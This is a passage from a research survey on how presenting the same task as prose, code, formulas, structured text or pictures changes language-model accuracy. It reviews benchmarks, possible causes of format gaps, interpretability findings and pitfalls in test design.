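| All puzzles | 83.5 / 82.1 | −1.4 | 77.5 / 72.7 | −4.8 |
| Concepts | 90.4 / 85.8 | −4.6 | 86.7 / 77.3 | −9.4 |
| Numbers | 87.8 / 75.6 | −12.2 | 79.4 / 68.9 | −10.5 |
| Sameness | 84.5 / 89.3 | +4.8 | 82.1 / 81.0 | −1.1 |
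| Size | 97.2 / 93.1 | −4.1 | 93.1 / 87.5 | −5.6 |
| Spatial relations | 74.4 / 79.2 | +4.8 | 70.0 / 66.7 | −3.3 |

Claude's overall scores with words and with programs were close, but its programs did better on rules about space and about whether objects were the same, which are easier to express as measurements. Its programs did worse on conceptual rules and on numbers. Langenfeld and colleagues suggest that number puzzles are hard to program because each drawing may need to be divided into parts in a different way. GPT-4o did better with words in every category, which may be because it is weaker at programming.

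The researchers also combined the two methods, using programs when any qualified and words otherwise. This raised Claude's accuracy to 86.5 percent and GPT-4o's to 79.0 percent. On the original task of finding the rule, the combined method raised Claude from 44 solved puzzles to 51 and GPT-4o from 24 to 31, compared with a human average of 47.

These results don't isolate the effect of format. The rule was in prose in both conditions, and the program condition added an interpreter, ten attempts and tuning on labeled examples. As in the arithmetic experiments, the comparison therefore combines the effect of writing code with the effect of running it. The model also has to see the shape itself in the first condition, while image-processing software can measure its pixels in the second. Claude's advantage on spatial rules could come from those measurements.

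Results on other grid puzzles also suggest that software can help models read images. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), three reasoning models did much better when given the grids as text than as images. Access to Python raised their accuracy on the images, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in an image, a mistake that a program could avoid by measuring the grid.

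A researcher could test the effect of format alone by giving the model the same rule as a finished `classify_image` function and as equally precise prose, then comparing its accuracy on the two. The function would be supplied as text with the cutoff filled in, and the model would have no interpreter to run it. A system such as *RuleForge* (2026) could help supply the pictures, since it trains one model to explain visual rules and to write programs that draw scenes following or breaking a given rule.

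### The same problem as a picture, formula, program or story

In *IsoBench*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave models the same problems in several forms. For example, models had to decide whether a mathematical function was even, odd or neither when given it as a plotted curve, a formula in LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) or Python code. Problems about networks came as a drawing, a matrix showing the connections, or a story, such as one about whether a driver can get from one city to another.

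The table shows accuracy for three models from that period. Each cell lists the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, in that order.

| Task | Picture (%) | Formula or matrix (%) | Code (%) | Story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, odd or neither | 56.3 / 47.9 / 43.2 | 77.1 / 49.0 / 73.7 | 67.7 / 48.2 / 77.6 | – |
| Convex or concave curve | 74.8 / 54.3 / 49.6 | 65.6 / 85.2 / 91.4 | 66.0 / 87.9 / 93.0 | – |
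| Number of breakpoints in a line | 5.9 / 1.2 / 31.7 | 86.7 / 100 / 98.4 | 96.1 / 100 / 90.2 | – |
| Are two points connected? | 75.8 / 50.8 / 53.1 | 80.5 / 50.0 / 82.0 | – | 95.1 / 75.0 / 94.5 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 36.7 / 13.3 / 12.5 | 32.8 / 15.6 / 56.3 | – | 56.3 / 19.5 / 73.4 |

The models usually did better with text than with pictures. Fu and colleagues report an average difference of 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini. There were exceptions. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on convexity when it was given the picture.

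Code had no consistent advantage over formulas. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with code on even and odd functions but better on breakpoints, while Claude did the opposite. Both forms are formal notations, so this comparison doesn't test prose.

The network problems are a closer test of prose against formal notation. All three models did better with the story than with the matrix on both network tasks in the table, by 4 to 25 points. On a third network task, deciding whether two networks have the same structure, most scores were near the 50 percent expected from guessing, and GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better with the matrix. A matrix is declarative, so these results are only indirect evidence about programs, as are GPT-4's better results with English than with PDDL on Blocksworld.

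Some of the versions also contain different information. GPT-4 Turbo identified the winner of a chess game 85.7 percent of the time from a list of moves and 54.3 percent from a picture of the final board. These two versions fail Simon's test of informational equivalence because the moves determine the final position but can't be recovered from it.

A related problem arose with the science questions. Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 describe the figures, but it often added reasoning and outside knowledge, which raised scores. One of the researchers then wrote the descriptions by hand. Anyone who uses a model to convert pictures into prose or code could have the same problem.

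### Whether the text and the picture lead to the same answer

A model can score about the same on two versions of a task but answer many of the individual questions differently. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,200 multiple-choice questions about chess, chemistry, music and networks. Each domain has a standard kind of picture and a standard text notation. For example, a chess position can be shown in a picture of the board or written as a line of letters and numbers that records where the pieces are.

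Eighteen of the 21 models did better with text. The table shows four of them. Its last column estimates how often the two answers would match if they were unrelated.

| Model | Text (%) | Picture (%) | Same answer (%) | Expected if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 34 |

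The estimate extends a calculation by Tang and colleagues to two unequal accuracies. Two unrelated answers match if both are right, or if both are wrong and happen to pick the same one of three wrong options. For GPT-5, this gives:

0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) / 3 = 0.53

GPT-5's answers matched about 10 points more often than this. Even that difference could arise without any shared reasoning, because some questions are easy or hard in both forms.

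The advantage of text over images varied widely by subject. GPT-5 scored 80.6 percent on music when given text and 34.3 percent when given sheet music, but it did slightly better on chess when given a picture. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.4 percent on networks when given text and 39.4 percent when given drawings. The text in all four domains is formal notation, so SEAM doesn't show how the models would do with prose.

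van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, kept the wording of each question the same and changed only whether it arrived as text or as a picture of that text. A third version mixed the two. The researchers first had each of their 15 models copy out the text in the picture, then based their main results on questions that the model had read perfectly. This made it unlikely that misread words explained the differences.

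The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and on 150 new puzzles made of simple equations. The last column is the share of puzzles on which the model gave the same answer to all three versions.

| Model | MMLU, text / picture (%) | Equations, text / picture (%) | Equations, same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3 / 87.8 | 98.7 / 97.3 | 91.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 / 85.1 | 96.7 / 97.3 | 92.0 |
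| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3 / 83.5 | 87.2 / 75.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 / 77.0 | 65.3 / 62.0 | 39.3 |
| Mistral Small | 84.1 / 82.5 | 60.7 / 62.0 | 41.3 |

Mistral Small's accuracy was nearly the same in both forms, but it gave the same answer to all three versions of a puzzle only 41.3 percent of the time. The pictures may not have caused all of the disagreement, because rewording a hard question can also change a model's answer.

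Across all the tests combined, the models did significantly better with text than with pictures. But on the new equations, only nine of the 15 models did better with text, and six did better with pictures. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with text. Given the split result on the new equations, the overall advantage may instead exist because the models had already seen the older tests as text during training.

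Asking a model to copy out the text before solving the problem raised GPT-5-mini's score by about 1 point on each test but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's MMLU score by 13 points. According to the supplement to *Same Content, Different Answers*, GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with thinking mode off. These two models might answer more consistently with more reasoning.

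### When the text version is code

Suppose a model solves 80 percent of problems when they are presented as code and 60 percent when they are presented as pictures. Part of the 20-point difference could be an advantage of code over prose rather than of text over pictures. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) chose IsoBench's LaTeX formulas over its code for this reason, writing in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* that "Code and prose are not interchangeable inputs to a language model".

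The difference between code and pictures has two parts:

**code − picture = (code − prose) + (prose − picture)**

A study that tests only code and pictures can't separate the effect of using code from the effect of using text. For example, a model might score 80 percent when the task is given as code and 60 percent when it is given as a picture. If the model would have scored 60 percent from prose, the 20-point difference comes entirely from using code instead of prose. If it would have scored 80 percent from prose, the difference comes entirely from using text instead of a picture.

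IsoBench's network problems show how much the choice of text can matter, with a matrix in place of code. On maximum flow, GPT-4 Turbo scored 36.7 percent from the picture, 32.8 percent from the matrix and 56.3 percent from the story. A tester who used the matrix would find text slightly worse than pictures, while one who used the story would find it almost 20 points better:

- **Matrix − picture:** 32.8 − 36.7 = −3.9
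- **Matrix − story:** 32.8 − 56.3 = −23.5
- **Story − picture:** 56.3 − 36.7 = +19.6

The choice between formulas and code also matters. On even and odd functions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20.8 points higher with the formula than with the picture, and 11.4 points higher with the code than with the picture.

Some published comparisons of text and images use code as the text. *Benchmarking Multi-Image Understanding in Vision and Language Models* (2024) replaced images with source code for two groups of questions and found that the text usually worked better than the images. The researchers warned that the text may have used fewer tokens, which would make the prompt easier to handle.

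Models can do better with text than with images even when the text isn't code. In *VOILA* (2025), GPT-4o solved 22 percent of a set of visual analogies when given three images and 49 percent when given prose descriptions of the images. The descriptions may have made the important details easier to find.

*World to Code* (2024) compares code with prose for describing images. One model described each image, and a separate text model, Qwen-1.5-14B, answered questions from the description. In one setting, accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about photos, was 8.2 points higher with code-like descriptions than with detailed captions. But the models that wrote the code and the captions had different training data and could include different details, so accuracy may have been higher with code because it included more useful details.

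Models sometimes perform better when they receive code as an image instead of text. *Seeing is Coding* (2026) supplied the same source code both ways on four programming tasks to isolate the effect of the image. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well or better with images on all four. On one task, detecting duplicate code, images raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score by 42 percent.

Javadov and colleagues' results show that text still had a large advantage for 2026 models, even without code. The researchers named the start and end points in the maximum-flow prompts because the drawing marked them by color and the matrix could not. The models answered without extended thinking. The first column of results gives F1 scores and the second gives accuracy.

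| Model | Even or odd, formula / picture | Maximum flow, matrix / picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.4 / 85.5 | 96.9 / 73.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.4 / 84.3 | 81.3 / 39.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.4 / 85.2 | 100 / 71.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98.4 / 87.6 | 100 / 71.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.4 / 76.0 | 26.6 / 55.5 |

Text did better in 19 of 20 comparisons across ten models and two tasks. The exception was Qwen3.5 9B on maximum flow. On even and odd functions, scores from the formulas are now so high that replacing the formulas with code could hardly improve them.

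These gaps can also depend on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra to both answer and report how it had used its inputs, its maximum-flow score from the picture rose from 39.1 to 62.5 percent, and its score from the matrix fell from 81.3 to 69.5 percent. The advantage of text shrank from 42 points to 7. Missing or unreadable answers counted as wrong, so they may account for part of the change.

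### Drawing the picture that code describes

Code can also be the input when a picture is the output. SVG is a text format for graphics that web browsers and other software can display. This invented example draws a red circle to the left of a blue rectangle:

```xml
<svg width="100" height="100">
  <circle cx="30" cy="50" r="20" fill="red"/>
  <rect x="60" y="30" width="30" height="40" fill="blue"/>
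</svg>
```

*Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave SVG code to systems that can produce both text and images. Each system had to describe the scene briefly and then draw it without ordinary SVG software. The examples ranged from one shape to overlapping shapes and reused symbols. A vision-language model compared the results with the correct picture and scored the description, the shapes and colors, and the positions. The table gives these scores out of 100.

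| System | Description | Shapes and colors | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-image | 71.6 | 83.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nano-banana) | 75.0 | 36.5 | 33.7 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 36.0 | 23.5 | 20.3 |
| Bagel | 53.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Imagen 4 | – | 54.8 | 51.6 |

The task can show whether a system understands graphics code and whether it can turn that code into a picture. Scoring the two abilities separately helps locate the problem when a system fails. Bagel described many scenes correctly but could barely draw them, so its low image scores don't mean it failed to understand the code. Gemini's description score was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's, but its drawings scored less than half as high.

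The task can't show whether code is a better format than prose, because it has no equivalent prose version. "A red circle to the left of a blue rectangle" leaves out the sizes and exact positions given in the SVG. A fair prose version would have to include every coordinate and ask for the same drawing. Grading errors are a separate source of uncertainty in multimodal tests, although the automated judge's scores correlated well with human scores for shapes (0.84) and positions (0.76).

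In a further experiment, adding a prose description as an intermediate step modestly improved GPT-image's drawings, mainly the positions. Working alone, GPT-image scored 81.5 on shapes and colors and 66.2 on positions. Those scores rose to 83.6 and 68.6 with GPT-4.1's description, and to 83.7 and 72.6 with a correct description. These results measure the value of an extra step and don't compare two versions of the same instructions.

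Counting shapes is a simpler test of whether models understand graphics code, because they don't have to draw. In *A failure of Imagination* (2026), models counted the shapes of each type in a scene and did far better when given the picture than when given its source code. Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap, and language models with added visual training did about as well from the code as their text-only counterparts. Text usually has the advantage, but the picture did here, perhaps because it shows the shapes directly, while a model given the code has to work out what the code will draw. An equivalent prose version would be hard to write, since a sentence such as "There are three circles and two squares" would give away the answer.

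## Why would the format change the score?

The accuracy gap between prose and program descriptions varies in size and direction, so it is unlikely to have a single cause. At least five causes are plausible, and several can affect the same task at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Experiments could test each one.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
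| A skill learned in one format doesn't carry over to the other | Training in one format raises scores mainly in that format | Direct experiments on small models support it |
| Prose leaves choices open that a program settles | More precise prose closes the gap | A few direct tests support it in part |
| A program makes variables and order explicit | The program's lead grows as there is more to keep track of | Mostly indirect, and mixed |
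| Familiar code triggers a remembered answer | The lead disappears after a small change to the procedure | Tests on code support it, but without matching prose |
| The formats differ in length or in how they split into tokens | The lead disappears when these are equal | One small test counts against length; tokens remain conjecture |

### Skills that don't carry over

A model that learned to schedule tasks mostly from code may have learned a method that works only on code. It would then do worse on the same problem described in words, even if the description were clear.

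Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested this with planning problems. Each problem lists the steps of an everyday task, the time each step takes and which steps must come first. The model has to find the shortest time the whole task can take if any number of steps can happen at once. For example, a salad takes 30 minutes to prepare, its dressing takes 10, and combining them takes 5. The salad and dressing can be made at the same time, so the answer is 35 minutes. In general, the answer is the total time of the slowest chain of steps that must be done one after another.

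The researchers wrote every problem in three versions.

| Version | What the model receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Sentences that give the steps, times and ordering rules | The shortest possible time |
| Graph | A list of which step leads to which, and the time for each step | The longest path from start to end |
| Code | A Python function that finds the longest path, and its input | The function's output |

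They trained models on 1,364 problems in one version, then tested them on 225 problems in all three. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers compared four training methods:

- The model learned from the problems and their final answers, with no working.
- It learned from correct solutions written by a larger model (distillation).
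- It learned from its own correct solutions, over ten rounds (a method called STaR).
- It tried each problem 16 times, and the training rewarded correct answers in the required form (a kind of reinforcement learning called GRPO).

With all four methods, models improved most on the version they had trained on. Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve scores on the word version, and even where it did, scores stayed well below those of models trained on words. Reinforcement learning gave the best scores when models were tested on the version they had trained on, but most of its advantage disappeared when they were tested on a different one. Larger models showed the same pattern.

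One test problem was a fishing trip that takes 80 minutes if someone buys the pole and the bait at the same time. A model trained only on graphs added up all six steps and answered 85. This mistake also points to a weakness in the comparison. In the graph and code versions, the stated task is to find the longest path, and the code includes the method. In the version in words, the task is to find the shortest time, and the model has to work out that this is a longest-path problem. Some of the poor transfer may therefore come from failing to recognize the problem rather than from being unable to use the skill in prose.

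Lin and colleagues then trained models on two versions in sequence. The table shows how the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored on problems written in words after reinforcement learning. An update is one adjustment of the model during training.

| Training | Accuracy in words (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 updates on graphs, then 40 on words | 78.2 |
| 80 updates on words | 69.8 |
| 40 updates on words | 53.8 |
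| Graphs and code together, then words | 53.3 |
| 40 updates on words, then 40 on graphs | 43.1 |
| 40 updates on code, then 40 on words | 38.2 |
| Graphs and words mixed together | 38.2 |

Training on graphs and then on words worked better than the same amount of training on words alone. It brought the small model level with GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. In the reverse order, the model scored about 11 points below one that had stopped after 40 updates on words, so the later training on graphs probably damaged what it had learned.

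The successful sequence started with graphs. Starting with code instead made the model worse. After 40 updates on code, it solved only 33.8 percent of problems even in code, so it had little skill to carry over. The benefit of starting with graphs also varied between models. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 63.1 percent with the same sequence and 61.3 percent with words alone, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

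Training may transfer better from words to code than from code to words. The researchers trained separate copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on math or physics questions in one format and tested each copy in both formats.

| Trained on | Tested in words (%) | Tested in code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math in words | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| Math in code | 24.0 | 58.5 |
| Physics in words | 47.5 | 49.0 |
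| Physics in code | 28.0 | 59.5 |

Models trained on words did slightly better when tested in code than in words, while models trained on code did far worse when tested in words. But these results don't include an untrained model, so the code questions may have been easier.

Lin and colleagues explain successful transfer as analogy, in which the model matches the structure of a new problem to one it has already learned. For example, two of their problems, buying headphones and mowing the lawn, seem unrelated, but both consist of one step, then two that can happen together, then two in a row. If models work by analogy, one very similar training problem should help more than many moderately similar ones.

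To test this, the researchers scored the similarity of problems by their step times and, with more weight, by how the steps connect. For the model trained on graphs and then words, accuracy correlated at 0.265 with the similarity of the closest learned problems and at 0.245 with the number of similar problems. The first measure also correlated more strongly with accuracy in the other comparisons, which fits the analogy account. But the difference is small, and the researchers tried about ten settings of each measure and reported the best. A correlation of 0.265 also explains only about 7 percent of the variation in accuracy. The similarity score ignores wording, so it can't be used to measure how much a change of format hinders an analogy.

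A skill can depend on wording even within prose. When the researchers rewrote the test problems in African American Vernacular English, the best small model's score fell from 78.2 to 57.3 percent and GPT-4o's fell from 78.2 to 72.4 percent. In contrast, *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, 2026) reports that models trained on made-up functions in one programming language could use those functions in other languages. Moving between programming languages may be easier than moving between code and words, although the two studies used different tasks.

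These experiments are the best evidence for any of the five causes, because the researchers changed the training and measured what happened. The results are harder to apply to large commercial models, which were trained on enormous amounts of both prose and code. If training on code were enough to make code the better format, OpenAI's `code-davinci-002` should have done better with code prompts on most tasks, but it did not.

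### Choices that prose leaves open

A sentence can have several reasonable readings, as when "it" could mean the card or the running total. A model that picks the wrong one will get the wrong answer even if it makes no mistakes afterwards. If this causes the gap, rewriting the prose more precisely should close it, and the wrong answers should be correct under one of the other readings.

Written instructions leave choices open for people too. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) studied how people handle these choices, using puzzles about colored grids from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver normally sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In this study, one person saw the examples and wrote instructions, and another had to solve the puzzle from the instructions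 alone. The resulting collection is called LARC.

For 354 of the 400 puzzles, or about 88 percent, at least one set of instructions led another person to the right answer. But on average, people following instructions succeeded only about half the time, and writers failed to solve the puzzle from their own instructions about a quarter of the time.

Acquaviva and colleagues labeled 532 phrases from the successful instructions. Many resembled parts of a program, such as "keep going until", which works like a loop. But phrases that told the reader what to do were only about as common as phrases that explained what kind of thing to look for or gave a way to check the result. Writers often repeated a step in different words, which helped rule out wrong readings.

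The instructions also relied on knowledge that the writer and reader shared. A person can write that one shape should move until it "bumps into" another, but a program needs an exact operation, which the researchers call `move_until_touches_block`, and definitions of "block" and "touching". The researchers built a programming language with 103 such operations, but they kept having to add more and couldn't guarantee that it covered every puzzle. Their software searched for a program that matched the instructions. It solved at most one of 183 test puzzles from the words alone, and 22 when it could also check its programs against the original examples.

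That software is a poor guide to current language models, which have learned much everyday knowledge from text. They may fill in the gaps in an instruction much as a person would, in which case open choices would do little harm. LARC also suggests how converting prose to code can remove useful information. A program that keeps only the steps loses the explanations and checks that made up much of the prose. Comments can preserve them, and removing comments from code lowered accuracy in the experiments by Puerto and colleagues.

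The banking procedures that Yu and colleagues tested are closer to a direct test of this explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash no longer scored higher with code than with prose once the prose was complete and well organized, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen2.5-7B did worse when the official content was written as code, and choices left open in the prose can't explain that.

Another way to estimate the effect of language is to remove the sentences. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* with MentalMap, a test about objects in 100 simulated houses. They described the same scenes in eight languages and in structured text, a version meant to separate spatial reasoning from skill with language. Some questions were about how the scene would look from another viewpoint, and others were about what had changed after a series of actions.

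| Model | Viewpoint, English / structured (%) | Changes, English / structured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4 / 34.2 | 52.4 / 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.3 / 29.3 | 61.2 / 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.4 / 22.0 | 56.9 / 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.7 / 19.7 | 48.9 / 65.7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 16.4 / 4.0 | 44.5 / 56.4 |

On viewpoint questions, structured text made no consistent difference. Of the 11 models with consistent scores in both formats, five did better with it, five did worse and one tied. On questions about changes, nine of the 11 did better with structured text, by 5 to 17 points. For GPT-4o, it removed about a fifth of the errors on changes and almost none of those on viewpoint, so most of the difficulty remained without the prose.

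People found the viewpoint questions hard too. When native speakers of all eight languages had only the text and could not take notes, they answered none of these questions correctly, but they got about 41 percent of the questions about changes right. These scores are rough because some groups had as few as three people per language and skipped questions counted as wrong.

MentalMap uses structured text rather than programs, so its results can't show how well the models would do with code. They suggest, however, that removing ordinary sentences helps more when a model has to track changes than when it has to imagine a scene.

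### Explicit variables and order

Code writes out updates that a sentence such as "Ada gives Ben 4 apples" only implies. This could help a model track state, the current value of everything that can change. If so, the advantage should grow with the number of changes, and prose that states every total and update should help as much.

The evidence on length is mixed. In La Malfa and colleagues' goods-exchange task, GPT-4o did better with code than with stories mostly on longer problems, as predicted, but GPT-4 did better with stories. Puerto and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made fewer errors in tracking facts when it worked from code, although they worded the questions differently in the two formats.

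The benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates the difficulty of the updates from the way they are written. It has four kinds of update, from easiest to hardest:

| Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | `x = 4` |
| Replace it with a new value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` |
| Change it using its current value | `x = x + 3` |
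| Swap it with another variable | `x, y = y, x` |

The researchers wrote each sequence in six text formats, including code, spreadsheet cells and the painting of a cube. All six describe the same updates in the same order. Even so, models with up to 7 billion parameters did much better when the text looked like RULER, an existing test of long inputs, than when it described spreadsheet cells. On the easiest updates, small models scored almost perfectly in the RULER format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format.

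Explicit updates are therefore not enough to make a format easy. One possible reason is that models saw more text like RULER during training. The experiment doesn't test this or compare ordinary prose with code.

State tracking remains difficult for recent models. The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well on the two easier kinds of update, but on the two harder kinds they were no better than chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A clearer format can help a model read an update correctly, but the model still has to carry it out. According to the benchmark's mathematical results, the limits of different model designs also depend on the kind of update, whatever notation is used.

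*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that models trained to follow objects through a series of rearrangements learned one of two methods. Prose and code might lead the same model to use different methods, but that is a conjecture.

Experiments on training data also suggest, more indirectly, that explicit structure helps. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 examples of code, then repeated the training with one feature of the code changed. Across 3,331 experiments, changes to the structure, such as removing all the spaces, lowered test scores more than changes to names or comments. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, while numbered steps in prose generally worked worst.

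This fits the idea that models benefit when the order and conditions are easy to see. But the researchers also counted pseudocode and prose steps as structural changes, so the average for that group combines helpful and harmful rewrites. They also changed the training data rather than the test questions, and a format that is good for training may not be the best one for a prompt.

### Remembered answers

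The experiments by La Malfa and colleagues with famous algorithms suggest that recognition affects scores on code. To show that recognition causes a format gap, a tester would need to present the original and altered procedures in both formats. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the original program and 70 percent on the matching prose, but 55 percent on both after the procedure is altered. The gap would fall from 20 points to zero, which would suggest that the program's higher score came from recognition. If the gap stayed at 20 points, recognition would be a poor explanation. Small variations would not be conclusive, because altering a procedure can also make it harder.

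Memory can favor prose as well. If a model has seen a story problem during training but not its translation into Python, it may do better with the story.

Models may also rely on surface features without remembering a whole answer. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* argues that current tests overestimate how well models understand code. It asks models whether two human-written programs do the same thing, both within one programming language and across languages. A large drop in accuracy across languages would suggest that the models depend on how the code looks. The same approach could work for pairs of prose and code.

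### Length and tokens

Two descriptions with the same content can differ greatly in length. In Lin's experiment, the salad problem takes a short paragraph in words, but the code version includes a function of more than 20 lines. With a longer prompt, the model has to find the relevant facts in more text. If length causes the accuracy gap, shortening the longer version to the length of the other without losing content should close the gap.

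In the household game that Li and colleagues tested, shortening the prose barely helped, so length explained little of the gap between formats, at least for GPT-4o-mini. But the cuts may have removed useful information, which would hide some of the benefit of a shorter prompt.

In the training experiments by Waheed and colleagues, versions with far fewer tokens than the original code often worked about as well, and sometimes better. The exception was writing code, where the models needed the extra detail. Smaller models were more sensitive to these changes. Since pseudocode and flowcharts were among the shortest versions, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from brevity and how much from a clear outline.

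How text splits into tokens could affect the score separately from the text's length. A model may handle a common word such as "total" as one token but a name such as `find_longest_path_from_source_to_target` as many. Unusual splits can obscure where one symbol ends and the next begins, and Tang and colleagues attributed some of the errors on specialized notation in SEAM to such splits. Code also contains indentation and punctuation that prose doesn't.

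If token splits cause the gap, changing a variable's name to one that splits differently should change the score, even if the new name is just as meaningful. Models that split text differently should also have different gaps. No one has tested these predictions on matched prose and programs. Earlier experiments that replaced names with random strings don't settle the question, because they changed both the meaning and the tokens.

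### Looking inside the models

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called internal states, and updates them through a series of layers. If the model represented a rule the same way whether the rule was written in prose or code, the format would be less likely to affect the answer. Researchers can directly compare the internal states that the two formats produce.

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) took 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a remainder or drawing a conclusion from an if-then rule, and wrote each one in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list. They then examined five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions.

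First, they trained a simple classifier to recognize the concept from the model's states in one format, then tested it on another format. It was right 33 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing, so the models represented some of the same information across formats. But overall, the states were grouped much more strongly by format than by concept.

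The researchers also transferred states between formats. For example, while a model read the mathematical version of a concept, they replaced its state at one layer with the state from the English version. They then checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

| State taken from → put into | Next tokens that stayed the same (%) |
|---|---|
| English → mathematics | 65–73 |
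| English → Chinese | 27–50 |
| English → Python | 16–22 |
| Python → mathematics | 14–35 |

Yuan and Su conclude that the main divide is between declarative and procedural text, because English and mathematics state facts while Python lists steps. The result for Chinese is hard to reconcile with this, because English and Chinese sentences are both declarative, but swapping their states changed the next tokens far more than swapping those of English and mathematics. The measure may partly reflect what the model is about to write, since Chinese text usually continues in Chinese and code as code.

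The versions also contained different information. In one English example, if it rains the ground is wet, it rains, and the ground is therefore wet. The Python version is a general function, `return q if p else None`, which includes nothing about rain or whether `p` is true. Some of the difference between the states could come from this missing content.

The researchers also found ten directions in each model's states that mainly carried the concept. When they transferred only those, 90 to 96 percent of the likely next tokens stayed the same. Ten directions are a tiny part of a state with at least 1,600 numbers, so transferring ten random ones preserved even more, about 99 percent. The better comparison is with the ten directions along which the states varied most, which mostly carried the format. Transferring those preserved only 60 to 74 percent.

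Programming languages seem to share more with each other. Christensen found that models reuse representations in their middle layers across programming languages, and according to Yuan and Su, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found similar layers in models built for code. English and code also overlap to some extent. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that two Llama models pass through English-like states before producing code.

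A model may represent the same concept in two formats and still produce its answer in a way that depends on the format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared two sets of components, one chosen for its effect on the model's output and the other for representing the same concept consistently. In Llama 3.1 70B, states from the first set grouped by question format, while states from the second grouped by concept. The formats in that study were types of question, so it is not yet clear whether the result applies to prose and programs.

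None of these studies connects the internal states to a gap in accuracy. An experiment could test for a connection by recording a model's states and answers on the same paired items. If differences in representation cause the gap, the model should most often succeed in one format and fail in the other on the items whose states differ most between formats.

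## How can a real format effect be told from a flaw in the test?

A model can score differently on prose and programs because of the format, or because something else differed between the two conditions. The versions may contain different information, or the grading software may miss more correct answers in one format. The model may get more examples, a longer answer limit or an interpreter in only one condition. Answers also vary from run to run. Any of these can create a gap or hide a real one, and testers can check for each.

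### Checking that the versions match

A tester can ask someone who has seen only the prose to write a program from it, then compare that program's output with the original's on many inputs. Random inputs are good at finding common mismatches. If the two programs disagree on 1 percent of inputs, 300 random inputs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those. To find rarer mismatches, the tester has to choose inputs where a rule's conditions change, such as ties, zeros, empty lists or, in the card game, an even card with an odd running total.

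Two versions of a task can have all the same answers and still contain different information. The tester should list every fact, name, condition and request in each version and look for anything that appears in only one. This check would have revealed the tool name that differed between the prose and the pseudocode in FlowBench's flight-booking scenario.

If the versions differ in content, the tester can write each version's content in both formats, as Yu and colleagues did with their banking procedures, to see how much the content matters.

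### Correct answers marked wrong

A model may answer `print(16)` after reading a Python program and "The answer is 16" after reading prose. Grading software that looks for the words "The answer is" will mark only the second answer right.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much rigid grading inflates the apparent effect of a prompt's wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method ignored the model's written response and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. For questions about stories, it counted the words the response shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference was "50 years". They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each response meant the same as the correct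 answer.

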